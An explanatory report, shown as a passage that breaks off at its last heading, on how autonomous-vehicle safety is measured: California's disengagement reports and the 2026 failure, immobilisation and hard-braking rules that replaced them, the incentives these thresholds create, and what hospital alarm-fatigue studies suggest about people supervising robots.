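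The delays would probably be modest, because collisions are rare. Companies reported 927 crashes of automated vehicles to NHTSA in the year before June 2026. If each had blocked a lane for an extra half hour, the total would have been about 464 hours nationwide.

The main objection is that some blocked lanes do much more harm than others. A car that stops in a quiet street for ten minutes is a nuisance, but one that holds up an ambulance could cause a death. San Francisco's complaints about such stops were well known before the October crash. In January 2023, the county's transportation authority described unplanned stops that lasted from minutes to hours, often on downtown streets, at intersections and on routes used by buses or cyclists. Cruise agreed to halve its fleet in August 2023, after its cars had blocked emergency responders and frozen at intersections, and one had collided with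 a fire truck. Koopman suggests that such criticism may have encouraged a design that moved the car off the road as soon as possible.

Most of those complaints were about cars that stopped because of a fault or a situation the software couldn't handle, which happens far more often than a collision. Stopping for every fault would make that problem worse, and stopping abruptly in traffic can also cause a rear-end crash, as Cruise acknowledged in its hard-braking recall. With a minor sensor fault and a clear view of the roadside, a car should usually pull over. After a collision, there is more reason to stay put. The car has often stopped already, so staying there adds no sudden braking, and someone may be lying where the software can't detect them.

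The evidence therefore favours always staying put after a collision, at least until a person confirms that the car can move, and choosing between the other responses when there has been no impact. A car on a railway crossing would need an exception. Waiting does less harm if people nearby can get the car moved. A 2024 California law requires companies to provide an emergency telephone line and allows emergency officials to move a driverless car or have it moved.

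People at the scene may also need the car to stay still. Emergency crews reached the woman in San Francisco about eight minutes after the crash and asked the remote staff over the car's voice link not to move it while they freed her. A bystander had called the crews. Koopman found no sign that anyone at Cruise or its contractors had called them, and recommends that remote staff alert emergency services immediately whenever they suspect an injury.

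## California's disengagement reports and what replaced them

Crashes such as Pony.ai's and Cruise's are too rare to show quickly whether a company's cars are improving. For more than a decade, people could look for an earlier sign in California's disengagement reports, in which companies listed how often their test cars had switched out of autonomous mode because of a failure or for safety. Dividing a company's test miles by its disengagements gave a simple score, but that score depended heavily on thresholds the companies chose themselves. In April 2026, the state replaced the reports with several narrower ones.

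### Who could trigger a disengagement

The old rule, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations, applied when the technology detected a failure and autonomous mode switched off, or when safe operation required the test driver to take control immediately. For a car with nobody in the driver's seat, it covered any deactivation needed for the safety of the car, its occupants or the public, according to the California State Assembly.

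Companies had to report when a driver took over to avoid a truck, but not when a driver took over to park at the end of a shift. Many cases were less clear. A driver who took over because a cyclist ahead was wobbling may have prevented a crash or may just have been nervous, and the company had to decide whether safety had required it. The number of reported disengagements therefore depended on how high the car's failure score had to be before it handed over control, how worried drivers had to be before they stepped in, and how the company interpreted the rule afterwards.

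Companies filed the reports once a year, giving the location and circumstances of each disengagement. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) lists what they could leave out: simulations, driving on private roads or in other states, and systems below Level 3 on SAE International's scale, which a driver must constantly supervise.

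The biggest omission was driving under a deployment permit, which a company needs to charge passengers. Waymo's cars averaged about 22 million miles a year from 2023 to September 2025, but the company's entry in the last disengagement report covered only 3.3 million. As a company's cars became good enough for commercial service, the reports covered a shrinking share of their driving.

### The last full year

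Test cars drove more than 9 million miles on California's public roads between December 2024 and November 2025, and 4.19 million of those miles were driverless. The company figures below come from *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, a summary of the state's files by the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog.

| Company and year | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
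|---|---|---|---|
| Nuro, 2024 | 210,544 | 103 | 2,044 |
| Nuro, 2025 | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |
| Waymo, 2025 | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Zoox, 2025 | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |

Nuro is developing a robotaxi with Uber, and Consumer Watchdog used the figures to argue that the technology isn't ready for the public. The 646 miles between disengagements is an average, so Consumer Watchdog's headline that Nuro "could not go 700 miles without human intervention" doesn't follow from it. If disengagements happened at random at that rate, about a third of the stretches between them would be longer than 700 miles.

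The fall is too large to be chance. If Nuro's disengagement rate had stayed constant, about 149 of its 347 disengagements over the two years would have come in 2025, but 244 did. Zoox's figure is much less certain because it rests on only 20 disengagements. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 39,000 to 99,000 miles per disengagement.

Even the low end of that range is about twice Waymo's figure, but that doesn't show that Zoox has the safer car. The DMV warns that the reports are not designed for comparing companies, and an example with a single imaginary car illustrates why.

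### One car with two thresholds

Suppose a test car drives 100,000 miles and meets 400 doubtful situations. In 300 of them its failure score is moderate, and carrying on would lead to a crash 0.5% of the time. In the other 100 the score is high, and carrying on would lead to a crash 5% of the time. The driver takes over only when the car hands over control.

With a low threshold, the car hands over in all 400 situations, while with a high one it hands over only in the worst 100 and drives through the rest itself. Handing over also has a risk, which depends on how alert the driver is. The table uses assumed crash rates of 0.1% per handover for an alert driver and 1% for an inattentive one.

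| Threshold on the failure score | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement | Expected crashes, alert driver | Expected crashes, inattentive driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 400 | 250 | 0.4 | 4.0 |
| High | 100 | 1,000 | 1.6 | 2.5 |

Raising the threshold, without any other change to the car or the roads, improves the published score from 250 to 1,000 miles per disengagement. It also causes four times as many crashes if the driver is alert, but reduces crashes if the driver is inattentive, because handing control to that driver is more dangerous than driving through a moderately doubtful situation. The score rises by the same amount in both cases, so readers can't tell from it whether the car has become safer or more dangerous.

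The same thing happens if a company tells its drivers to take over at the first sign of trouble. This produces more disengagements and probably a safer test. A company worried about its published score therefore had a reason to tell drivers to wait longer before taking over.

### Checking the rates against crashes

One company's data are usually too thin to show whether disengagement rates predict crashes. Suppose test cars crash once every 100,000 miles. Nuro's cars would then be expected to have 1.6 crashes over their 2025 mileage, or about 5 if their crash risk had risen as much as their disengagement rate. There would be about a one-in-five chance of three or more crashes at the lower risk, and about a one-in-four chance of three or fewer at the higher risk. Three crashes would therefore be weak evidence about whether the risk had tripled.

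Pooling data from many companies gives an analyst more crashes to study but mixes different thresholds, drivers and roads. It can also produce a false correlation if the analyst compares totals instead of rates, because a company that drives more miles will tend to have more disengagements and more crashes even if the two are unrelated.

Crash records from tests with a driver present are also a flawed way to judge a car that will later drive alone, because they measure how well the car and driver perform together. A car that makes many mistakes can have a good record if its drivers catch them, but those mistakes matter most when no driver is there to catch them.

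Crash statistics are a slow alternative to disengagement reports. Consumer Watchdog quotes a RAND Corporation report that self-driving cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes billions, to demonstrate their safety in terms of deaths and injuries. That is probably why people kept using the disengagement reports despite disliking them. In *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports*, Hawkins called them a reminder of how little there is to measure the success of autonomous vehicles.

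### Trends within one company

The best defence of the figures is that a company's own trend can still be informative. Its engineers know whether they have changed the threshold, the instructions to drivers or the test routes. If none of these has changed and a new version of the software goes twice as far between disengagements, it has probably improved. The DMV made a related claim when it described the reports as a source of insight into each permit holder's operations.

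Outsiders have more trouble interpreting a trend in disengagements, because it can also come from a change in where the cars drive. Suppose a car disengages once every 5,000 miles in the suburbs and once every 500 miles downtown. It averages about 2,050 miles between disengagements if 16% of its miles are downtown, and about 645 if 75% are. Nuro's entire fall in miles between disengagements could come from such a shift, with no change in how well the car drives on either type of road. It could also come from a new vehicle, more cautious drivers or worse software.

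The locations and causes in the state's files could help separate these explanations. A reader could check whether Nuro's disengagements had moved to different streets or had a new typical cause. But the files recorded only total miles, not miles on each kind of road, so disengagement rates for each kind would still be hard to calculate. A fall as steep as Nuro's is a good reason to ask the company what changed, which is a more modest use of it than Consumer Watchdog's.

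### Why the state dropped them

When the California DMV revised its draft rules in December 2025, it cited comments that disengagement reports led companies to report routine events unrelated to safety. Its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* endorses replacing disengagement reports with reports of system failures. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* concludes more bluntly that the old reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The DMV wanted data that reflected performance problems instead of operational decisions or conservative safety practices.

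That objection is right about the score in the two-threshold example, which makes the cautious setting look worst. But the DMV somewhat overstates its case when it says the old rule covered any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. The rule's wording covered only detected failures and takeovers that safety required. If companies were reporting routine takeovers, the state could have enforced or clarified that wording instead of ending the count.

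The new rules took effect on 28 April 2026. The California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out which reports each type of permit requires:

| Permit | System failures | Immobilised vehicles | Hard braking | Miles driven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | Monthly | None | Monthly | Monthly |
| Driverless testing | None | Monthly | Monthly | Monthly |
| Deployed service | Quarterly, Level 3 only | Quarterly, Levels 4 and 5 | None | Quarterly |

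A Level 3 car needs a person ready to take over, while Level 4 and 5 cars can reach a safe stop without one. Companies must report crashes under every permit, starting immediately. Monthly reporting began on 26 August 2026, and the first quarterly reports were due by 30 September. Since 1 July, police officers have been able to issue a notice when they see a self-driving car break a traffic law, and the company normally has to forward it to the DMV within 72 hours.

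The main improvement is that deployed services must now regularly report on more than crashes. The DMV can also calculate a rate of immobilisations per mile for cars that carry paying passengers, which the old reports left out. The new rules may not last. The law firm Covington notes that the California Teamsters, a union, have promised legal action and that leading state and federal policymakers have promised to overturn or otherwise negate the rules.

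### What counts as a system failure

The California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, which contains the legal text for test cars, defines a system failure as a malfunction that prevents the driving system from reliably doing its part of the driving, including when its performance is degraded or inhibited. A company testing with a driver must report the time, place and cause each time the driver takes over in response to such a failure.

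The rule also requires companies to report a takeover whatever later simulations predict. Otherwise, a company could have replayed a takeover in simulation, found that the car would have avoided a cyclist, and left the takeover out of its report. The requirement is a sensible precaution because simulations can be wrong about the very situations that cause trouble.

It is less clear whether the new rule covers a takeover when nothing has broken but the software makes a bad decision. If Uber's driver in Tempe had taken over in time, the old rule would clearly have covered the takeover, because safety required it. The new rule would cover it only if the company regarded the software's wrong prediction of the woman's path as a malfunction or degraded performance. The form's list of causes supports a broad reading, since it includes the actions of other road users as well as software problems.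 But a company could argue for a narrow reading, on the grounds that the software was working as designed.

So the new count still depends on each company's own judgement. Two companies with the same car and drivers could report different numbers of system failures, as they could have with disengagements.

### Is a stop ended by remote advice an immobilisation?

For driverless cars, the DMV collects data on vehicles that get stuck. The legal definition of an immobilisation has several conditions, and a stop has to meet all of them:

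1. The car is operating without a driver and stops in an active travel lane on a public road.
2. It cannot continue the driving task.
3. Someone has to retrieve it, or a person has to drive it, either at the scene or remotely.

The last condition makes the type of remote help important. The rules distinguish a remote driver, who steers, brakes or accelerates the car in real time, from a remote assistant, who gives it information, advice or a new goal but by definition does not drive it. If a car stops at a confusing junction and continues after an assistant confirms that the way is clear, the wording of the definition means that the stop is not an immobilisation, however long it lasts, because nobody has retrieved or driven the car.

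Another part of the same text, however, suggests that a stop can count as an immobilisation even if a remote assistant's command ends it. The report on each immobilisation has to state what finally moved the vehicle, and one of the listed answers is "moved by command issued by the remote assistant". This answer would have little use if such a command always kept a stop out of the category. It might apply when an assistant frees a car after the company has sent a crew to fetch it but before they arrive, although it is arguable whether the car then had to be retrieved.

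The definition probably takes precedence over the list, because the list only describes what a company must report about a stop that already qualifies. But a cautious company could reasonably report stops that don't meet the definition, and the DMV should clarify whether these count before anyone compares the numbers. The State Assembly cites the Waymo cars that stopped in San Francisco's December 2025 blackout as an example of immobilisation, even though any that moved on after remote advice would fall outside the definition.

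Under this reading, the category doesn't match the harm very well. It excludes a car that blocks a lane for 40 minutes while it waits for an assistant but includes one that a technician drives away after five minutes. A bill in the California Legislature's 2023–24 session would have instead based the test partly on whether the car was unable to continue for a significant time.

The details that companies must give about each qualifying stop are more useful than a count alone, which would not distinguish a car on a tram line from one in a quiet side street. They include how many minutes passed before a person drove the car away, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stood on rail tracks, and whether other cars from the same company were stuck within 50 metres. SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, welcomed the additions that help assess how stops affect emergency crews, rail services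 and other street users.

### The numbers in the braking rule

The braking rule has no such room for interpretation about what a failure is. A company testing cars must report any braking by the driving system that meets all of these conditions:

- The deceleration exceeds 5 m/s², about half the acceleration due to gravity, for at least 0.5 seconds.
- The braking reduces the car's speed by at least 3 m/s (6.7 mph).
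- The road has a speed limit of at least 35 mph.

A few invented cases show where the lines fall. They assume constant braking and ignore the time the brakes take to build up force.

| Braking | Speed removed | Speed limit | Reported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1 m/s² for 0.6 seconds | 7 mph | 45 mph | Yes |
| 4.9 m/s² for 4 seconds | 44 mph | 45 mph | No, too gentle |
| 9 m/s² for 0.4 seconds | 8 mph | 45 mph | No, too short |
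| 7 m/s² for 1.9 seconds | 30 mph | 30 mph | No, road too slow |

The rule covers brief, hard braking but not an emergency stop on a 30 mph street, where a car is more likely to meet pedestrians. Deployed services don't file braking reports, so a commercial taxi fleet that braked as readily as Cruise's would have nothing to report under this rule unless it crashed.

The State Assembly connects the braking reports to rear-end crashes. It cites an analysis that found rear-end crashes made up 58% of the autonomous vehicle crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022, and mentions the federal investigation of Cruise. The reports should therefore help find cars that brake for no good reason, but they are much less useful for finding cars that brake too little. Uber's car in Tempe lost only about 4 mph in the last 1.2 seconds before it hit the woman, so it wouldn't have met the conditions for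 a report.

Each report has to include the type of object that triggered the braking, its distance and the speed at which the car was approaching it. "No recognized object" is one of the possible answers. These details allow a rough check of whether the braking was necessary. If the object keeps moving at a constant speed, or is standing still, the car needs a steady deceleration of

v² / (2d)

to avoid it, where v is the closing speed and d is the distance. Suppose a car is closing at 15 m/s and brakes at 6 m/s². If the object was 40 m away, 2.8 m/s² would have been enough, so the software either overreacted or expected the object to do something else. If it was 18 m away, the car needed 6.25 m/s², and the better question is why it didn't start braking earlier.

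The DMV originally wanted companies applying to test without a driver to describe the causes of each braking event and what they had done about them. It dropped this requirement because collecting the information by hand would have been burdensome. The DMV can still request details of particular incidents, but for most events it will have to infer the cause from the numbers.

### Designing to stay below the line

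Designers can tune a car to avoid crossing a fixed reporting threshold. The easiest way to avoid braking reports would be to limit automatic braking to 4.9 m/s². The car in the earlier braking example, travelling at 45 mph with an obstacle 30 m ahead, stops just short if it brakes at 7 m/s². At 4.9 m/s², it hits the obstacle at 23 mph, and the company has to file a crash report instead.

That trade would be foolish in a single case where the obstacle is real, but it is more tempting across many false alarms. If only one hard-braking event in a hundred is necessary, the limit removes a hundred reports and allows one crash, which may not happen for months. Companies that want to remove the test driver have a particular reason to care about the count, because an application for a driverless testing permit must include the previous year's braking events.

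The reporting threshold can also encourage better driving. If the software recognises the same obstacle at 45 m instead of 30 m, the car can stop at 4.4 m/s² without triggering a report, and drivers behind it get more time to react. The DMV would see fewer reports in either case, so to tell the two cases apart it would also need to look at crashes and at whether the cars had begun to brake earlier.

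The reports can partly reveal whether a company limits its cars' braking to stay under the 5 m/s² reporting threshold, because each one includes the highest braking rate, averaged over half a second. If the cars often brake at 6 or 7 m/s² but almost never at 5.1, the company has probably set such a limit. If they never exceed 5 m/s², there are no reports to examine. The DMV could fill this gap by requesting a summary of all braking above, say, 3 m/s², which would show any cluster just below the threshold.

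A company can also keep its numbers low by telling its test drivers to take over early. The braking rule covers only braking by the driving system, and a takeover counts as a system failure only if it responds to a malfunction, so early takeovers can reduce both counts. Under the old rules, they could have increased the company's disengagements. The change makes testing safer, because drivers no longer have a reason to delay a takeover to keep the numbers low. But quick takeovers can also keep a car's weaknesses out of the record, which matters when the company applies to run the car without a driver.

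The immobilisation rule creates the most worrying incentive, although it doesn't contain a number. A stop counts as an immobilisation if the company sends someone to drive the stuck car away, but probably not if it waits for a remote assistant to free the car. A company that wants a low count might give the assistant another 20 minutes while traffic builds up behind the car. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains that the agency can respond with limits on a company's fleet size, location or speed, so a company could benefit from a low count.

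A time limit would work better here. If the DMV counted every stop in a travel lane that lasted more than, say, five minutes, a company could improve its figures only by getting cars out of the way sooner, whoever or whatever moved them. It might aim for four minutes and 50 seconds, but that would still be better than 40 minutes. The rule would need to guard against cars moving before it was safe, for instance with an exemption after a collision. Hard braking is different because a car sometimes should brake hard, so a low count isn't necessarily good.

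## Hospital monitor alarms and the people who answer them

California's reports record when a test driver took over or a driverless car got stuck, but they contain little about how well people respond to a machine's alerts, which hospitals have studied for years. A bedside monitor works much like a robot's failure monitor. It compares measurements such as heart rate and blood oxygen with fixed limits and sounds an alarm when one goes outside them. A nurse, who often has other patients, then has to decide whether to come.

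### Two and a half million alarms in a month

For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm in five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, during March 2013. The monitors of 461 patients produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 were audible, or 187 per bed per day. Four nurse scientists then used the stored recordings to judge 12,671 alarms for six kinds of heart rhythm disturbance and found that 88.8% were false.

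One patient, whose heart signal was weak in most of the sensor leads, accounted for 5,725 of the judged alarms. Even if all of those were false, about 80% of the remaining alarms were false too. The team judged only alarms that had occurred, so the study can't show how many emergencies the monitors missed.

A correct alarm may also need no action. The monitors correctly detected ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, 168 times, excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Only 12 of these episodes lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening. Hospital researchers therefore call an alarm actionable only if it is correct and someone needs to act on it. A non-actionable alarm is the closest hospital equivalent of a robot's false alarm.

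Drew and colleagues describe a widely reported case from 2010 in which a patient's heart stopped after several low-heart-rate alarms that nobody on the unit remembered hearing. US government investigators named alarm fatigue as a contributing cause. The term has no universally accepted definition, according to the 2025 review *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*.

### Do nurses respond more slowly?

In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. Of the alarms about patients' conditions, 12.9% were actionable in intensive care and 1.0% on a general ward. The team then timed how long nurses took to check on a patient after a potentially critical alarm when no clinician was in the room. They grouped these alarms by how many non-actionable alarms the same patient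 had set off in the previous two hours.

| Earlier non-actionable alarms | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: three-quarters within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: three-quarters within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 8.0 min | 9.8 min | 17.8 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 17.8 min | 11.6 min | 22.4 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 28.4 min | 8.3 min | 57.6 min |

In intensive care, responses slowed at every level. On the ward, the median response time hardly changed, but after 80 or more non-actionable alarms, a quarter of responses took nearly an hour or longer. In a statistical model fitted to the same data, response times rose from 2.8 to 8.5 minutes in intensive care and from 7.7 to 15.6 minutes on the ward.

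The groups with the most earlier alarms contained only 27 alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward, and the study included too few nurses to adjust for workload. A nurse busy with another child will respond late and may also leave a loose sensor to set off repeated alarms, which would produce the same pattern without any fatigue. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that a later study involving Bonafide found response times also depended on how long the nurse had been working, how ill the patient was and how many patients each nurse had.

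More recent evidence suggests that staff can keep responding quickly to the alarms they consider most serious, even when alarms become more frequent. In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments over two months. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm the most severe alarms, and an extra 128 alarms an hour added only one second. For less severe alarms, the median was 132 seconds, and five extra alarms an hour added about a second.

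The severe alarms had their own sound, which supports giving a robot's request to abort a different signal from its routine questions. But the researchers couldn't tell which alarms were real, and staff could confirm an alarm without helping the patient. Some of the 20 staff interviewed thought frequent alarms delayed responses, while others believed colleagues still reacted quickly to the severe ones.

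### Answering an alarm and trusting silence

In laboratory experiments, people soon learn to ignore alarms that are often false or answer them more slowly. Bonafide and colleagues cite 1995 work by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton on probability matching, in which people answer alarms about as often as the alarms prove real. If 30% of alarms are real, people answer about 30% of them, and if they can't tell which are real, they catch only about 30% of the real ones. Under the cost rule, people who can't tell the alarms apart should answer all of them if the average harm averted outweighs the burden of checking, and none otherwise.

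Psychologists use "compliance" for responding to an alarm and "reliance" for getting on with other work while the alarm is silent. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested whether false alarms reduce only compliance and missed events reduce only reliance. They had 32 students use a joystick to track a moving target while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge for failures. Three groups had an automated aid that was meant to speak when a failure occurred, and a fourth group had none.

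Each student completed 80 trials, half of which contained a failure. The two faulty aids were both right in 60% of trials but made opposite mistakes:

| Aid | Failures signalled | False alarms | Average response time | Failures the student reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 0.82 s | |
| Perfect | 40 of 40 | 0 | 0.42 s | 96% |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 of 40 | 32 | 1.91 s | 93% |
| Prone to misses | 8 of 40 | 0 | 0.88 s | 96% |

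Students using the miss-prone aid reported all of the failures it signalled and 95% of those it missed, which together give the last figure in the table. The aid with the more sensitive threshold signalled five times as many failures, yet the students using it reported slightly fewer. The three-point gap is too small to mean much in groups of about eight, but the aid's much higher detection rate brought no benefit.

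False alarms reduced both compliance and reliance. Students with the aid prone to false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond to a correct alarm, compared with 0.41 seconds with the perfect aid, probably because they checked the gauge first. They also tracked the target worse while the aid was silent, even though nothing was ever wrong when it was silent. They detected failures less accurately than students with no aid, counting both missed failures and needless reports.

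Misses mainly reduced students' reliance on the aid when it was silent. Students with the miss-prone aid answered its alarms as quickly as those with the perfect aid, but they kept checking the gauge themselves and did worse at tracking.

These students didn't match probabilities. Only 40 of the 72 alarms (56%) from the false-alarm-prone aid were real, but the students accepted 93% of the real alarms and 35% of the false ones. They could check each alarm against a gauge on the same screen, so matching is closer to a worst case for people who have no quick way to check. Unlike in most real work, failures were also common, and the students knew in advance which kind of mistake their aid would make.

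### Changing the limit itself

Many hospitals have tried to reduce alarm fatigue by changing the thresholds, often for oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin in the blood that is carrying oxygen. *Multi-parameter vital sign database to assist in alarm optimization* used 94,575 hours of recordings from 3,430 patients to simulate how many low-oxygen alarms each patient would have per day under different settings:

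| Delay before the alarm sounds | Limit 81% | Limit 85% | Limit 89% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 0.9 | 4.8 | 28.8 |
| 30 seconds | 0.7 | 3.7 | 22.8 |
| 40 seconds | 0.6 | 2.7 | 17.5 |

In a simulation, lowering the oxygen limit from 89% to 85% removes 83% of the alarms at the shortest delay. Doubling the delay removes about 40%, because many drops in oxygen correct themselves within seconds. The simulation can't show whether any of the removed alarms would have helped a patient.

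In practice, alarm reductions have ranged from modest to very large. *Reducing the Frequency of Pulse Oximetry Alarms at a Children's Hospital* (Berg, Johnson and Nyberg, 2023) describes widening the default oxygen limits outside intensive care. Alarms fell by 17.9%, from 30.57 to 25.09 per patient per day. As the team intended, the change removed mostly the mildest alarms, those for saturations of 88% or more, while alarms for lower readings fell only from about 18 to 17.

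McCauley, Schroeder and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic widened the oxygen alarm limits for newborns from 90–95% to 86–97% and lengthened the alarm delay from 10 to 20 seconds (*Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit*, 2021). They wanted to reduce low-priority oxygen alarms that stopped by themselves, 98% of which had needed no action during an hour of observation. These alarms fell from 14 to 5 per patient-hour. The unit was also trying a new sensor, but the rate was only 6 after it went back to the old one, so the new settings probably explain most of the drop.

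*Mitigating Alarm Fatigue and Improving the Bedside Experience by Reducing Nonactionable Alarms* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2024) describes a combination of graded delays and alarms that sounded only under certain conditions. The median number of alarms per patient per day fell by 75% in a children's intensive care unit and by 82% in a cardiac unit. The reduction lasted at least two years.

A designer who borrows the idea of an alarm delay has to set its length by how fast the danger develops. Twenty seconds is reasonable for a low-oxygen alarm because a small drop usually leaves time to act, but even one second was a long time for Uber's test car in Tempe.

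### Could the studies have detected harm?

None of the three hospital teams found that patients were worse off, but their ability to detect harm varied. McCauley and colleagues measured the share of time infants spent in the target oxygen range, which was 50% both before and after. That would reveal a general decline in oxygen control but not a rare injury. The whole project included 40 infants, so an injury that affects one infant in 40 on average would have a 36% chance of not occurring during it.

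Yang and colleagues found no increase in emergency calls, emergency transfers or resuscitations in about 2,000 patient-days per period. If resuscitations normally happened once in 1,000 patient-days, each period would average two. Four or more would occur by chance about 14% of the time, so even a doubled risk could easily go unnoticed. Berg and colleagues covered 120,408 patient-days, and the safety measures they tracked remained stable. But their study compared different periods between 2019 and 2022, when the pandemic was changing which children came to hospital.

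The evidence that staff respond better afterwards is mixed. Nurses in the study by Yang and colleagues said they were better able to respond to alarms. At the Mayo Clinic, 37% of staff said before the changes that they had witnessed a delayed response to an urgent situation because of alarm fatigue. Afterwards, 34% said so, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of that 34% may have been recalling incidents from before the changes.

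Recent reviews haven't closed these gaps. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (2026) found only nine eligible studies from 2021 to 2025 and lists only non-randomised designs. A stronger test would remove alarms at random and count the harm they are supposed to prevent. *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment* describes a trial of this kind. It randomly assigned 18 wards to reduce or eliminate alarms that sound when a patient gets up, and its main outcome was the rate of falls. Falls are frequent enough to make such a trial practical, whereas a trial that counted cardiac arrests on ordinary wards would have to be very large.

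### One limit for everyone, or one for each patient

A patient in the San Francisco study had a persistent irregular heartbeat and a heart rate that averaged 130 to 135 beats per minute, at or just above the default upper limit of 130. Over six days, the monitor produced 15,433 alarms for a high heart rate and 15,296 for the irregular rhythm, about 211 an hour in total. Drew and colleagues point out that the nurse could have raised the limit to 150 and changed the rhythm alarm to a silent message.

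On hospital wards, 9% to 25% of patients account for most of the alarms, according to *Safety Huddle Intervention for Reducing Physiologic Monitor Alarms*. Adjusting the limits for a few patients can therefore prevent many alarms while leaving the limits unchanged for everyone else. Similarly, if one arm with a scratched lens or one awkward loading bay caused most of a robot fleet's false alarms, the operator could adjust the threshold for that arm or bay alone, although cleaning the lens would be better than adjusting the arm's threshold.

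Someone must have the authority to change an alarm limit. At the hospital where Bonafide and colleagues filmed, nurses needed a physician's order to do so. Ron, Barnett and colleagues (2025) report in *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment* that most Israeli hospitals have also historically reserved this decision for physicians, which limits how quickly staff can respond to patients' needs.

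Hospitals can instead start from the number of alarms that staff can handle. *Discrepancies between Promised and Actual AI Capabilities*, a review, describes a project that aimed for two alarms per patient per day and reached 2.3 after adjusting its thresholds and delays in four rounds. The 736 patients had fewer emergency calls than patients in the five months before the monitoring system was introduced. This suggests that a monitoring system with few alarms can be better than no system, but not that it is as safe as one with stricter limits.

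### From nurses to people supervising machines

The closest experiments involve simulated drones. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) had people fly a mission, search the ground for targets and watch for system failures. Some had an aid with a low threshold and many false alerts, while others had one with a high threshold and many misses. In discussing this experiment, Dixon and colleagues explain that frequent false alarms drew people's eyes to the gauges and away from their other tasks, although the sample was too small for firm conclusions. They also mention similar effects when one person supervised several drones.

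Experience with a robot also affects how much people trust it. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), people watched videos of a robot moving objects, then bet $2 on the robot or a coin toss. If the robot failed and then succeeded in the same video, they rated it as reliable as a robot that hadn't failed. This suggests that one visible failure won't keep a supervisor watchful for long, although the experiment didn't involve alarms.

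There is much less evidence about people who answer alarms from robot arms. Li and colleagues say that a controlled study measuring costs, errors and delays is still needed to determine the practical value of acting on a robot monitor's warnings. The detection rates reported for SAFE, FAIL-Detect and similar monitors describe the software alone. Nurses, students and drone operators all seem to respond worse when false alarms are common, so robot supervisors probably do too, but the size of the effect may differ.

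The kind of harm may differ too. A patient's condition can worsen until the nurse arrives. If a robot arm pauses safely by itself, a late answer only delays the work, and the greater danger is that a bored supervisor approves the next movement without looking properly, which response times can't measure. When a car hands control to its driver, the driver has only a few seconds to respond, and a late response can be as bad as none.

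### When a more sensitive threshold catches fewer failures

Let m be the share of failures that trigger an alarm in time, and h the share of those alarms that a person answers correctly and soon enough. Let u be the chance that the person notices a failure without an alarm. The share of failures that the person and the monitor catch together is

m × h + (1 − m) × u.

Compliance affects h and reliance affects u. The students with the miss-prone aid did well because they kept checking the gauge, which made u very high. Someone supervising 40 robots can't watch them all, so u is close to zero and the catch rate is roughly m × h. Lowering the threshold on a failure score raises m, but the extra false alarms can lower h.

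This example uses the robot arm whose failure scores average 0 in successful runs and 3 in failed runs, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. It assumes that 100 of 10,000 runs fail and that the supervisor has no quick way to tell a real alarm from a false one. The last three columns show how many failures supervisors catch, depending on how they behave.

| Threshold | Alarms | Real alarms | Answers every alarm | Matches the share that are real | Halfway between the two |
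|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.645 | 586 | 91 (16%) | 91 | 14 | 53 |
| 2.326 | 174 | 75 (43%) | 75 | 32 | 54 |
| 3.000 | 63 | 50 (79%) | 50 | 39 | 45 |

The most sensitive threshold is best with a tireless supervisor, but with one who matches probabilities, it catches only 14 failures, compared with 39 at the least sensitive threshold. For the supervisor in the last column, lowering the threshold from 2.326 to 1.645 more than triples the number of alarms and reduces the number of failures caught by one.

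A designer can use this without knowing exactly how people behave. Lowering the threshold from 2.326 to 1.645 raises the number of failures the monitor catches from 75 to 91, so it helps only if h stays above 75/91, or 82%, of its earlier value. In the children's intensive care unit, nurses answered 75% of alarms within eight minutes when there had been few non-actionable ones, and fewer than half after 80 or more. If false alarms reduced a robot supervisor's response rate that much, and a failure could wait only eight minutes, the supervisor would respond to fewer failures in time with the more sensitive threshold.

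A team can estimate h by staging a few harmless failures during ordinary shifts, including late in the shift, and recording how often the supervisor gives the right answer in time. Measuring h in an hour-long test with fresh volunteers would probably make the sensitive threshold look better than it is.

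## Waymo's confirmation requests in the San Francisco blackout

Even a careful supervisor can't help a car while its question is waiting behind hundreds of others. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had this problem on Saturday 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic signals went dark, and many of Waymo's cars stopped at intersections to wait for a person to confirm that they could go.

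### From noon to six o'clock

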